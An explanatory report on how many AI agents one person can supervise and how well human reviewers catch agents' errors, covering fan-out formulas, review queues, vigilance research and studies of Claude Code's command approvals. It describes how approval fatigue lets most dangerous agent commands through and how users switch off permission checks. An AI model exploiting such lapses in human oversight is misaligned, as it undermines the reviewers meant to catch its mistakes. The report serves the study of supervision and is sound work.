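Choosing a better moment to switch can make switching less disruptive. Workers in the 2005 study said that interruptions were worse in the middle of a task than at a natural breakpoint, such as the end of a telephone call. Those who sat next to their teammates had more of their work periods interrupted than those who sat apart (63% against 49%), yet they worked for about two minutes longer before switching. Mark and colleagues think this is because neighbours waited until they heard someone finish a call. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the explanation fits Leroy's finding that unfinished tasks are harder to leave. A supervisor can apply this by finishing the section of a report they are checking before answering an agent.

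When there is no good stopping point, a note can preserve the context. Half of the 14 people Long and colleagues interviewed kept files recording what each agent had decided and done. One kept a file for each task, with the plan, the attempts so far and the work remaining. Like the arithmetic sign in the laboratory, such a note shows the person what comes next and helps them recall a goal that has faded from memory. Agents can write these notes, but an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably describe it wrongly too, so supervisors also need a record of their original request.

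Batching means letting several agents finish and then dealing with them together. Danjou says it helps him more than any software he has installed, though this is only one person's experience. Its main benefit is that it reduces interruptions to the supervisor's own work. If three agents finish while a manager is writing a budget, dealing with each one immediately means the manager has to leave the budget and work out where they left off three times. Waiting until the end of a section means doing so once, although the manager still has to switch between the agents. The agents sit idle while they wait, so both the benefit of batching and the number of agents worth running depend on how much the delay matters.

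Grouping similar work can reduce the switches within a batch, provided that the same rules apply to all of it. An insurance supervisor, for example, would do well to review all the motor claims before the household claims. Rogers and Monsell found that switching impaired performance more when the display included a character belonging to the other task, because it brought the wrong rules to mind. Alternating between two policies that look almost identical but exclude different things could therefore be harder than alternating between two that look nothing alike.

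## How many AI agents can one person direct at once?

One person can probably direct two to four AI agents at once on substantial work that they intend to check, and far more on small jobs that need little checking. The number depends mainly on how long each agent can work alone and how much of the supervisor's time it needs afterwards. Robotics researchers expressed this relationship as a formula in the early 2000s. The formula also gives a useful upper limit for AI agents, but it omits several things that lower the number in practice.

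### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots or agents that one person can keep usefully busy. Olsen and Goodrich derived it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, using the example of a simple robot that travels in the direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock. Neglect time is how long the robot makes acceptable progress on its own. Interaction time is how long the user then spends working out where the robot is and giving it a new direction.

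Suppose a robot works alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention. It takes up five minutes in every 25, or a fifth of the user's time, so five such robots would take up all of it. In general:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The extra robot is the one the user is attending to while the others work. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used the same idea to work out how far a robot's autonomy and interface free the user for other tasks, such as running more robots.

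Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Goodrich found that users often stepped in before the robot detected a problem, such as a dead end ahead, and did so sooner if they did not trust it. An AI agent that misreads its instructions in the second minute and carries on for an hour has a neglect time of two minutes, even though its log shows an hour of uninterrupted work. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* bases its version of the formula on activity time, the time a robot can act before it needs a new command, whether or not anyone would be comfortable leaving it alone for that long.

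Estimates of fan-out vary widely with the robots' abilities. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) put it at 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not, so a robot took up about 43% or 60% of the user's time, respectively. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites simulations in which operators controlled one to twelve aircraft or one to eight ground vehicles.

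### Longer runs and longer reviews

For an AI agent, interaction time has to include the time the supervisor spends answering its questions, reviewing the result and setting the next task. It should also include the switch cost, because the agent waits while the supervisor remembers what the agent was doing. The table shows how these times, in minutes, affect fan-out.

| Neglect time | Interaction time | Switch cost | Fan-out |
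|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| 60 | 20 | 3 | 3.6 |

If each switch takes three minutes, the first supervisor can direct only 3.5 agents instead of five, so three agents leave some slack and four are too many. Using agents that run three times as long does not necessarily help. If an hour of work takes 20 minutes to review, fan-out is only four even before counting switching time. Longer autonomous runs raise fan-out only if review time grows more slowly than run time. They do require less frequent switching, so the two cases have almost the same fan-out once the table includes switching time.

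Time spent giving instructions can also cancel the benefit of a long autonomous run. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that works alone for a long time but accepts orders only in formal logic. Writing those orders could take the user so long that the extra autonomy is worthless. A detailed specification for an AI agent carries a similar risk, although Willison found that it can save time later by making the result easier to review.

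A higher fan-out does not always mean that more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time. Likewise, a supervisor who spends five minutes on each result can handle at most 12 results an hour, whether the agents take 20 minutes or 40 to produce each one. The slower agents have a fan-out of nine instead of five, but unless each result is worth more, the supervisor has more agents to track without getting more done.

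### Agents that wait for the operator

The formula assumes that the person responds as soon as a robot needs them. Cummings and Mitchell corrected this by adding the time a vehicle spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. If agents with 20 minutes of neglect time and five of interaction time also wait five minutes for attention, fan-out falls from five to three.

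To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, nine of them military cadets or officers, each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences. The aircraft flew themselves, but the operators had to change the plan when something unexpected happened, which it did seven times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other. The longest waits, which averaged 264 seconds, occurred when the operator had not realised that anything was wrong. Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue and 82 seconds while the operator solved the problem. The simulation ran faster than real time, so the proportions are more informative than the seconds.

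In the busier session, including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. It fell least with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted periods when the operator was likely to be overloaded and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked aircraft that needed attention. Only three people used each version, too few to rank the versions reliably, but unnoticed problems made up a similarly large share of the delay in all of them.

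AI agents can send a notification when they stop, which should prevent some of these waits. But in a survey that Long and colleagues gave before their experiment, 11 of 16 developers said they had missed changes in an agent's status. And an agent that has not detected its own mistake will not send a notification about it.

The correction suits aircraft better than office work, because an aircraft that waits may fly into danger. If an agent spends 80% of its time waiting for a person or dealing with one, close to the waiting share reported at Anthropic, the corrected formula gives a fan-out of 1.25, even though its supervisor may be content to leave it idle. The waits also depend on the number of vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell measured them with four aircraft, and an operator with two would have had shorter queues. They present the result as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could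 control, not a prediction.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses average times, but agents' demands are uneven. Five agents that each need five minutes of attention in every 25 never have to wait if they finish one after another. If they all finish at once, the last waits 20 minutes, and if one needs half an hour of help, the other four may all stop. The supervisor also has to choose which agent to deal with next, and Olsen and Goodrich's early experiments suggested that this takes more effort as the number of robots grows, so interaction time rises with fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich thought that the effort of understanding each robot's situation after a switch was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a model that is more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time.

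The formula also assumes that each agent's work is independent. But two coding agents may edit the same file, or one may build on a decision that another is about to reverse. Of the 16 developers in the survey by Long and colleagues, 14 had experienced overlapping or conflicting edits. One of the 14 people they interviewed separately found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another. The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the number of agents, since three agents form three pairs and six form 15. Most of the people interviewed therefore divided the work so that agents would not change each other's output, which limits how many agents a project can use.

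Quality can suffer before the supervisor runs out of time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. A supervisor who kept to that limit could run 3.5 agents instead of five in the first example, and only about 2.5 after allowing for the time lost to switching. The 70% threshold comes from control tasks and may not apply exactly to reviewing documents or code. But a supervisor who runs as many agents as the formula allows has no time left to think about doubtful results, and will probably accept some they should have questioned.

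### Developers running several agents

The ParallelPilot experiment (Long and colleagues, September 2026) shows how many agents developers ran when nobody required them to check the work. Each of the 16 participants worked on two small apps, one with the supervision tool and one without. They had 20 minutes for each app and six tickets (written change requests) to complete. Without the tool, they could still open several sessions of an ordinary coding assistant and keep notes. The researchers varied which app and which condition came first.

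| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they expected to supervise comfortably in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Feeling of control, from 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Unless otherwise labeled, the figures in the table are averages. The difference in feeling of control could be due to chance. The tool may have helped more than the completion figures suggest, because anyone who finished all six tickets had no more to work on. However, 15 of the 16 participants described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel, and people with established habits might gain less.

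The figure of four agents is participants' own estimate of how many they could comfortably supervise, given after a task that did not require them to review or merge any code. The researchers checked only that each completed ticket corresponded to a change in the code, and did not measure how well participants understood or verified those changes. Nine participants said the tool made no difference to how easily they could verify the agents' output, four said verification was easier with it, and three said it was easier without it. One described "a tendency to just keep going forward" when using the tool, and was less likely to inspect the work closely.

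The tool therefore made it quicker to find the agent that needed attention and recall what it was doing, but judging the result took as much effort as before. In a job where most of the interaction time is review, a similar tool would probably raise fan-out much less. The experiment was also too short for participants to forget much, so its results may understate how hard it is to return to an agent after several hours.

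The people Long and colleagues interviewed had more experience, and most ran two to four sessions at once. Each person's maximum was usually between three and eight, though one had given small, isolated problems to 20 agents in the cloud.

### Which agent gets an answer first?

When several agents have questions for the same person, the order of the answers affects how long everything takes. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this problem mathematically, using the example of a manager whose agents each handle a purchase. An agent that doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time can check earlier orders, ask the manager, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as comparing costs.

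In each period of the model, an agent can either search or work, and it can also submit a question without using any of its time. The manager is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each. The aim is to minimise a total penalty for delays, searches, interruptions to the manager and the time the manager spends answering.

Each failed search makes the next one less promising, because the answer may not be in the records at all. If p is the probability that the records contain it and α is the probability that one search finds it when they do, the chance of success after k failures is:

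pα(1 − α)^k ÷ (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

With p at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%. An agent with nothing else to do should keep searching until the chance of success is too small to justify another search, and then ask.

An agent that still has other work should often ask its manager sooner, even before it is stuck, because the manager might answer while it works. Searching for the answer itself would take time away from that work. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the probability that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent is given one unit of other work. An employer who judges agents by how rarely they ask questions would therefore sometimes penalise the better strategy.

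Wang and colleagues also recommend that agents keep searching after they ask and withdraw the question if they find the answer. In another example, this lowers the total cost by little more than 1%, from 3.60 to 3.55, but it again raises the probability that the manager has to answer, from 50% to 75%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost the model assigns to the manager's time, which an overloaded manager might reasonably set higher.

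The manager cannot always choose the best question to answer first by scoring each task separately. Suppose delaying task A costs four times as much as delaying task B, but agent A has a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records and agent B only 10%. With just these two tasks, the manager should answer A first. If there is also a less urgent task C, whose answer is not in the records, the manager should answer B first while A searches, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the manager free to answer C. Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated separately for each task can produce the right choice in both cases.

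The proposed solution, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, calculates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other by sharing a manager. Suppose two agents are both stuck, neither can find its answer by searching, and the manager is available half the time. The agent answered second waits two extra periods on average. If each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for one task and 1 for the other, the manager should answer the task with the higher penalty first, and sharing the manager adds a penalty of 2. In each period, the policy chooses the actions with the lowest expected penalty, including the delays from sharing the manager for every pair.

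In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the best possible. Its average cost was also 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking or searching once and then asking. Most of that reduction came from each agent choosing sensibly between searching, working and asking, since a policy that did this but ignored the other agents did almost as well. The full policy's cost was only 1.1% lower on average. In larger simulations, this difference grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. Someone with three or four agents would therefore gain little from calculating the order of the questions, but a company routing questions from dozens of agents to one expert might gain a good deal.

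Wang and colleagues also tested the policy with AI agents that had to choose suppliers, using a scripted human who always gave the right answer. The agents made no mistakes. When the human was available only a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the policy cost 11.2% less than the one that ignored the other agents. That figure comes from only ten sets of tasks, and the saving varied greatly between them. When the human was always available and searching was still expensive, the two policies cost the same.

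The model leaves out much of what makes supervision hard. In it, searches never return a wrong answer, agents never guess, and nobody reviews the finished work. Every interruption carries the same penalty, so the manager gains nothing by answering three questions about similar purchases in a row. The advice that agents should ask early if there is other work to do, and keep looking for the answer in the meantime, is still sensible. The three-task example is a reason for the person answering to be wary of simply taking the most urgent question first, since the agent that asked it may be able to find the answer without help.

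### What supervisors do in practice

Practitioners report different numbers of agents, but their accounts fit the formula once the type of work is taken into account. Willison, for example, combined one significant change with jobs that needed little checking. Suppose the significant change needs 20 minutes of attention for every 20 minutes the agent works, and each of four minor jobs needs two minutes for every 18. The significant change then takes half of the supervisor's time and the minor jobs take a tenth each, for a total of 90%. The supervisor can keep all five agents busy, but two agents making significant changes would take all of their time. Danjou's five to twenty agents are also plausible if most need only brief attention, or if he lets them wait for his next batch.

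Osmani describes a supervisor who checks on agents periodically, as a manager would with a team. The supervisor is interrupted less often, but agents that get stuck sit idle until the next check. If the supervisor checks every hour, an agent that gets stuck after 20 minutes is idle for 40. The delay is reasonable if the supervisor spends the hour on something more valuable.

Long tasks do not guarantee long periods without attention either. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. If an agent works for six hours and needs help once, halfway through, its neglect time is three hours rather than six. The percentage does not show how often people intervened or for how long, and it excludes failed tasks, which may have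 taken even more of supervisors' time. A supervisor who leaves such an agent running overnight can expect to find it stuck fairly often.

The formula also applies outside software, but the ratio of the agent's working time to the person's review time can be very different. If an agent drafts a 9,000-word contract in ten minutes, a lawyer needs about 38 minutes just to read it once at an ordinary speed. Fan-out is then about 1.3, so the lawyer could not keep even two agents busy without leaving some contracts unread. If the agent instead spends two hours searching case law for a memo that takes 30 minutes to check, fan-out is five.

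## How often do human reviewers catch the errors?

Reviewers miss some errors in almost every setting studied, but the share they miss varies widely. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reported that radiologists missed 12% of a set of cancers when half of the images showed cancer, and 30% of the same cancers when about one image in a hundred did. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people who had to approve an agent's commands let through 86% of the dangerous ones. Reviewers miss more when they have been watching for a long time, errors are rare, they trust the machine or they read too fast. All of these conditions can occur at once when someone reviews AI output in bulk.

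### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer can accept an item that contains an error (a miss) or object to one that is sound (a false alarm). An accounts clerk who queries every slightly odd invoice will catch most of the wrong ones but also query many correct ones. If the clerk starts querying only glaring cases, there will be fewer false alarms, but the company will pay more wrong invoices. Psychologists would say that the clerk's criterion, which is how suspicious an invoice must look before the clerk queries it, has changed, while the clerk's sensitivity, the ability to tell good invoices from bad, has stayed the same.

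The detection rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer finds. It means little without the number of false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a detection rate of 100%. Reviewers can find more errors by being more suspicious, but they need more time, information or skill to find more without raising more false alarms.

False alarms easily outnumber real finds when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 invoices are wrong and a clerk mistakenly queries 5% of the others. The clerk raises 495 false alarms and catches at most 100 real errors. Since most of the queries turn out to be pointless, the clerk may understandably become more reluctant to raise them.

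### Long watches

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth measured how attention declines over time. Participants watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps for two hours and had to report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of these in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. In a 2008 review, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued that such tasks are demanding, even though they look easy.

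Mackworth's double steps were over in a moment, so his results apply most directly to people who monitor agents as they work, such as the hotel manager who watches an agent's conversations with guests. They apply less directly to reviewing a contract, which stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished with it.

Attention also lapses when the material stays in view. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. Each display remained until the person answered. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering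 accounted for most of the extra misses in the 10% group.

People also took longer to decide that there was no T when their minds had wandered. Someone who keeps a document open for ten minutes may therefore have spent several of them thinking about something else, and an employer who records reading times could mistake the extra time for care. The evidence on mind-wandering is self-reported, and searching for a T is much simpler than reading a contract, but a long run of correct documents could well have the same effect on a reviewer.

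### Rare errors

The prevalence of errors is the share of items that contain one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for as prevalence falls. Their volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to searching X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

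People miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they become less willing to report one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a review from Wolfe's research group, reports that they also raise fewer false alarms. People search less thoroughly too. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which they looked at fewer of the objects in each image and were quicker to answer that no target was present.

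This becomes a problem as agents improve, because their errors become rarer. The table applies Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates to an agent that makes errors in 10% of its work and a better one that makes them in 1%.

| | 10% errors | 1% errors | 1% errors, ten times the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Items with an error | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of errors missed | 16% | 30% | 30% |
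| Errors missed | 160 | 30 | 300 |

At the same volume, the better agent is clearly preferable, because 30 errors get through instead of 160. But organisations tend to use a better agent for more work. At ten times the volume, reviewers face the same 1,000 errors as they did with the worse agent and miss 300 of them instead of 160. The additional 140 are entirely due to the lower detection rate. Each customer is still safer, since 0.3% of items now contain an undetected error rather than 1.6%, but the organisation has nearly twice as many undetected errors.

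These miss rates may not apply to documents or code. The volunteers were not professionals, and they were searching for tools in pictures. Anyone who looks in the right place can see a tool, but they may still miss an error in a legal argument. Programmers can also test code by running it. The experiments give stronger evidence that detection rates fall as errors become rarer than they do about the size of the drop in a particular job.

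The best evidence on professionals is a hospital study by Evans and colleagues. They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of the images showed cancer. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session. Every reader found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic, at 20% against 27%, although that difference could be due to chance.

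Besides prevalence, the two conditions differed in that the radiologists knew the later session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them more careful in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real. The sample of 50 cancers is also small, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* mentions a similar pattern among newly trained airport screeners and specialists who read cervical cancer tests. It suggests that rarity might account for perhaps half of the cancers that screening misses.

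The overall error rate can understate how hard errors are to catch, because each kind of error may be far rarer than errors overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players screened luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An agent that drafts insurance letters might make some mistake in 5% of them, but confuse two policyholders in only one letter in 5,000. A reviewer used to correcting dates could easily overlook the mix-up.

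Training has not solved this problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only occasional bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, worked. The bursts also increased false alarms, which suggests that people had become more willing to report a target, and not necessarily better at spotting one.

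### Trusting the machine

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of experiments on automation bias, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, distinguishes failing to notice a problem because the machine did not report it from following the machine's advice when it is wrong. They found both kinds of error among experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent them. People check machines least when other tasks compete for their attention, as they normally do for someone supervising several agents.

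In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with about 82% when it was right. Among the least experienced, accuracy was about 20% when the suggestion was wrong and 80% when it was right.

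A wrong rating in that experiment did not necessarily mean a missed cancer. The result still matters for reviewers of AI output, who nearly always see the machine's answer before forming their own. As a precaution, they could work out a rough answer first. For example, a manager could estimate a project's cost before opening the agent's budget, although doing this for every item would use up much of the time the agent saves.

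### Reading too much, too fast

The most widely quoted limits on how fast programmers should review code come from a study of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. SmartBear, which sells code-review software, published it in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006). Reviewers who read faster than 400 or 500 lines an hour tended to report fewer defects per line, and SmartBear recommended reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. SmartBear had a commercial interest in the subject, and nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Reviewers may have read some code quickly because it was simple and had few defects.

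Kemerer and Paulk, who had no product to sell, reached a similar conclusion. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009) uses data from a programming course in which people reviewed their own work. They found that reviewing up to 200 lines an hour was effective, and that reviewers caught more than half of the defects in their code at that speed. At 200 lines an hour, the median pull request at the company He and colleagues studied would have taken about 10 minutes to review before the surge and about 18 minutes after it, so ten of the larger ones would take three hours.

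Slower reading can prevent only some kinds of miss. Researchers who track radiologists' eyes divide misses into three types, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The radiologist may never look at the tumour, may look at it for less than about half a second, or may study it and decide it is harmless. In the older studies, the three types were about equally common. A reviewer of text who slows down will skip fewer sentences, but will still approve a false statement if they don't know it is false.

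Finding one mistake can also make a reviewer less likely to report another. Radiologists have long called this "satisfaction of search", a misleading name because people do not always stop looking after the first find. If this also happens with documents, an editor who corrects a wrong date in an AI-written report may be more likely to overlook an invented quotation on the same page. Reading a second time for a different kind of error might help.

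### Approving an agent's commands

Manual approval was Claude Code's default until August 2026. It led to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 97% of the requests.

If 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 of them, so a 97% approval rate is not evidence of carelessness. Users rejected far more of Claude's plans, 39%. But users often reject a plan to direct the agent, since they may want something else, so the rejection rate is a poor measure of how well they spot errors.

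Anthropic hired a research firm to find out what people miss, and the firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew that the firm was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Once in each session, the firm replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

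The low detection rate fits the earlier research, since the testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones, from an agent that had given them no trouble. But they worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not destroy anything of their own. Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so readers cannot tell whether they had stopped reading or had become reluctant to object. The decline over the session may be partly an artefact, if the testers who got through the most requests also clicked fastest. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which it says blocked 89% of the same commands.

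Many Claude Code users have turned off some or all of its permission requests. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had written rules that approve broad classes of command in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Experienced users tend to watch the agent and interrupt when needed, but nobody seems to have tested whether this catches more dangerous commands than requiring approval for each one.

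### What people write about agents' code

Public records show how people respond to agents' code, but not how many errors they find. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents wrote for fairly popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI systems, and the remaining 16% had reviews involving a person.

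In projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of those written by agents and 30.8% of those written by people. The low overall figure therefore probably has more to do with which projects the agents were working on than with how reviewers treat agents.

About 26% of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Without these instructions and messages to other automated tools, the published counts work out to about 43 human comments per 100 agent-written pull requests and 74 per 100 human-written ones. The remaining comments still include remarks such as "lgtm" (looks good to me).

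Fewer comments could mean that people examined the agents' work less closely, that AI reviewers had already raised the obvious points, or that the changes were smaller. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size of the changes, and they counted silent approvals as no review. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than code written by people. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-generated code went through no more rounds than other code. More rounds may mean either that reviewers were more thorough or that there was more to correct.

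### Does polished work hide its mistakes?

People often judge a colleague's work partly by how polished it looks. If a junior analyst misspells the client's name and gives two tables the same number, a manager will probably check the calculations too. This is sensible, because carelessness in one part of the work suggests carelessness in the rest. But AI systems can write fluent sentences and neatly arranged code whether or not the content is right, so a reviewer who relies on polish would have no reason to look harder at the parts that are wrong.

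In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. They gave more weight to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who prompted the AI than to the usual signs of who wrote it. But their technical reasons for stopping a review, and the range of checks they made, were largely the same for both. The survey relies on what people say they do, and someone who distrusts AI code in principle may still approve it quickly when tired.

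Reviewers may also look for the mistakes people usually make and overlook unfamiliar ones. Wolfe's group placed a picture of a gorilla in chest scans that radiologists were searching for small white nodules, and only four of the 24 radiologists reported it. A reviewer who checks an AI-written memo for typos and clumsy phrasing might likewise not check whether the court case it cites exists, since few human colleagues would invent one.

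AI output is not always polished, though. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents write two research papers. The expert reviewers complained that the writing was dense and made it hard to tell what mattered, even though the researchers had already sent the papers back to the agents for a more readable version. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, so reviewers had obvious signs that something might be wrong.

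None of these studies directly tested whether polish hides mistakes, which would require putting the same error into a rough and a polished version of a document and comparing how often reviewers found it. The idea is plausible, but the studies show only that some reviewers have changed which signs they look for.

### Reviewers who know the question

Reviewers can do much better when they know the subject thoroughly, as they did with the two research papers. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference, and rejected both with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

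The agents had successfully done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, so a less informed reader could have found the papers impressive. The faults were mainly in the reasoning. One agent tried a few ways of detecting when a model's data had changed, found that they failed, and concluded that no method of that kind would help. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Even reading slowly, someone who did not know what else the agent could have tried would have struggled to see how large the leap was.

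Ordinary conference reviewers are less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues describe how the NeurIPS conference had separate committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and if the conference had repeated the process, it would have rejected around half of the papers it accepted. Reviewers often have only a few hours for a paper and may not be experts in its subject.

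The comparison is limited because it covered only two cases, and the authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Neither agent produced a good paper, so the comparison couldn't test whether the authors would have recognised one. Their detection rate could have been high simply because they were harsh. However, their objections were specific, and the AI tools that the agents used to review their own drafts had raised many of the same ones.

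Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because this kind of review takes experts days. The original authors had also spent months on their questions before they saw the agents' answers. Organisations usually give a question to an agent because nobody there has spent months answering it, so few could review much of their AI output this way.

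## What happens when work arrives faster than people can review it?

When work arrives faster than people can review it, some of it waits, some gets a quicker review and some takes effect without review. Delays grow well before reviewers reach their limit, because work arrives in bursts and some items take much longer than others. The shortage of review time also limits how much an organisation gains from faster writing and gives people a reason to skip checking or leave it to someone else.

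### How a review queue builds up

Take a reviewer who can do ten items in an eight-hour day, or one every 48 minutes on average. If an item arrived exactly every 48 minutes and always took 48 minutes, the reviewer could be busy all day and nothing would wait. The simplest model of a queue assumes instead that arrivals and review times are both random. The average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is then:

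average time in days = 1 ÷ (items the reviewer can do per day − items that arrive per day)

| Arrivals per day | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time per item | Average number of items waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |
| 10 | 100% | Never settles | Never settles |

Increasing arrivals from 9 to 9.9 adds only 10% to the work but makes the average time ten times as long. A busy hour always leaves a backlog, and the reviewer can't make up for it by using quiet hours to work ahead on items that haven't arrived. With little spare capacity, clearing the backlog takes so long that another burst usually arrives first.

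These are long-run averages. A reviewer who started with an empty desk and received 9.9 items a day would take years to reach the ten-day average, so the queue would seem to get slowly worse for no obvious reason. More predictable work shortens the average time. If every item took exactly 48 minutes, the average at nine arrivals a day would be 0.55 days instead of one. Agents may have the opposite effect, because a supervisor who starts eight of them in the morning could submit all their work for review before lunch.

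At the company He and colleagues studied, the load per reviewer doubled. For the reviewer in this example, the average time is about an hour and a half at five items a day, but if the load doubled to ten, the queue would never stabilize.

### Delay, thinner review or no review

If arrivals rise to 20 a day, the reviewer can keep to the same standard and let the backlog grow by ten items a day. After four working weeks it reaches 200 items, which would take another four weeks to review. To keep the average turnaround at one day, the reviewer would have to work fast enough to review 21 items a day, which leaves about 23 minutes for each instead of 48. The third option is to review nine items a day properly and let the other 11 through unreviewed, in which case the harm depends on which items are skipped.

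Delay is probably the hardest of these to sustain, because the people waiting complain. Less thorough review rarely draws complaints, since an approval after five minutes looks much like one after 50. The company studied by He and colleagues had both delays and less thorough review, and the delays eased mainly because fewer changes received a substantive review.

Organisations can also add reviewers or distribute the work better. If two reviewers each receive nine items a day in separate queues, an item takes an average of one day from arrival to finished review. If they share a single queue that receives 18 items a day, the average falls to about half a day, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. This works only if both know enough to review everything in the queue.

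### What a team can gain from faster writing

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the most that a process can gain when only part of it speeds up:

gain = 1 ÷ (share of time that stays the same + share that speeds up ÷ how many times faster it becomes)

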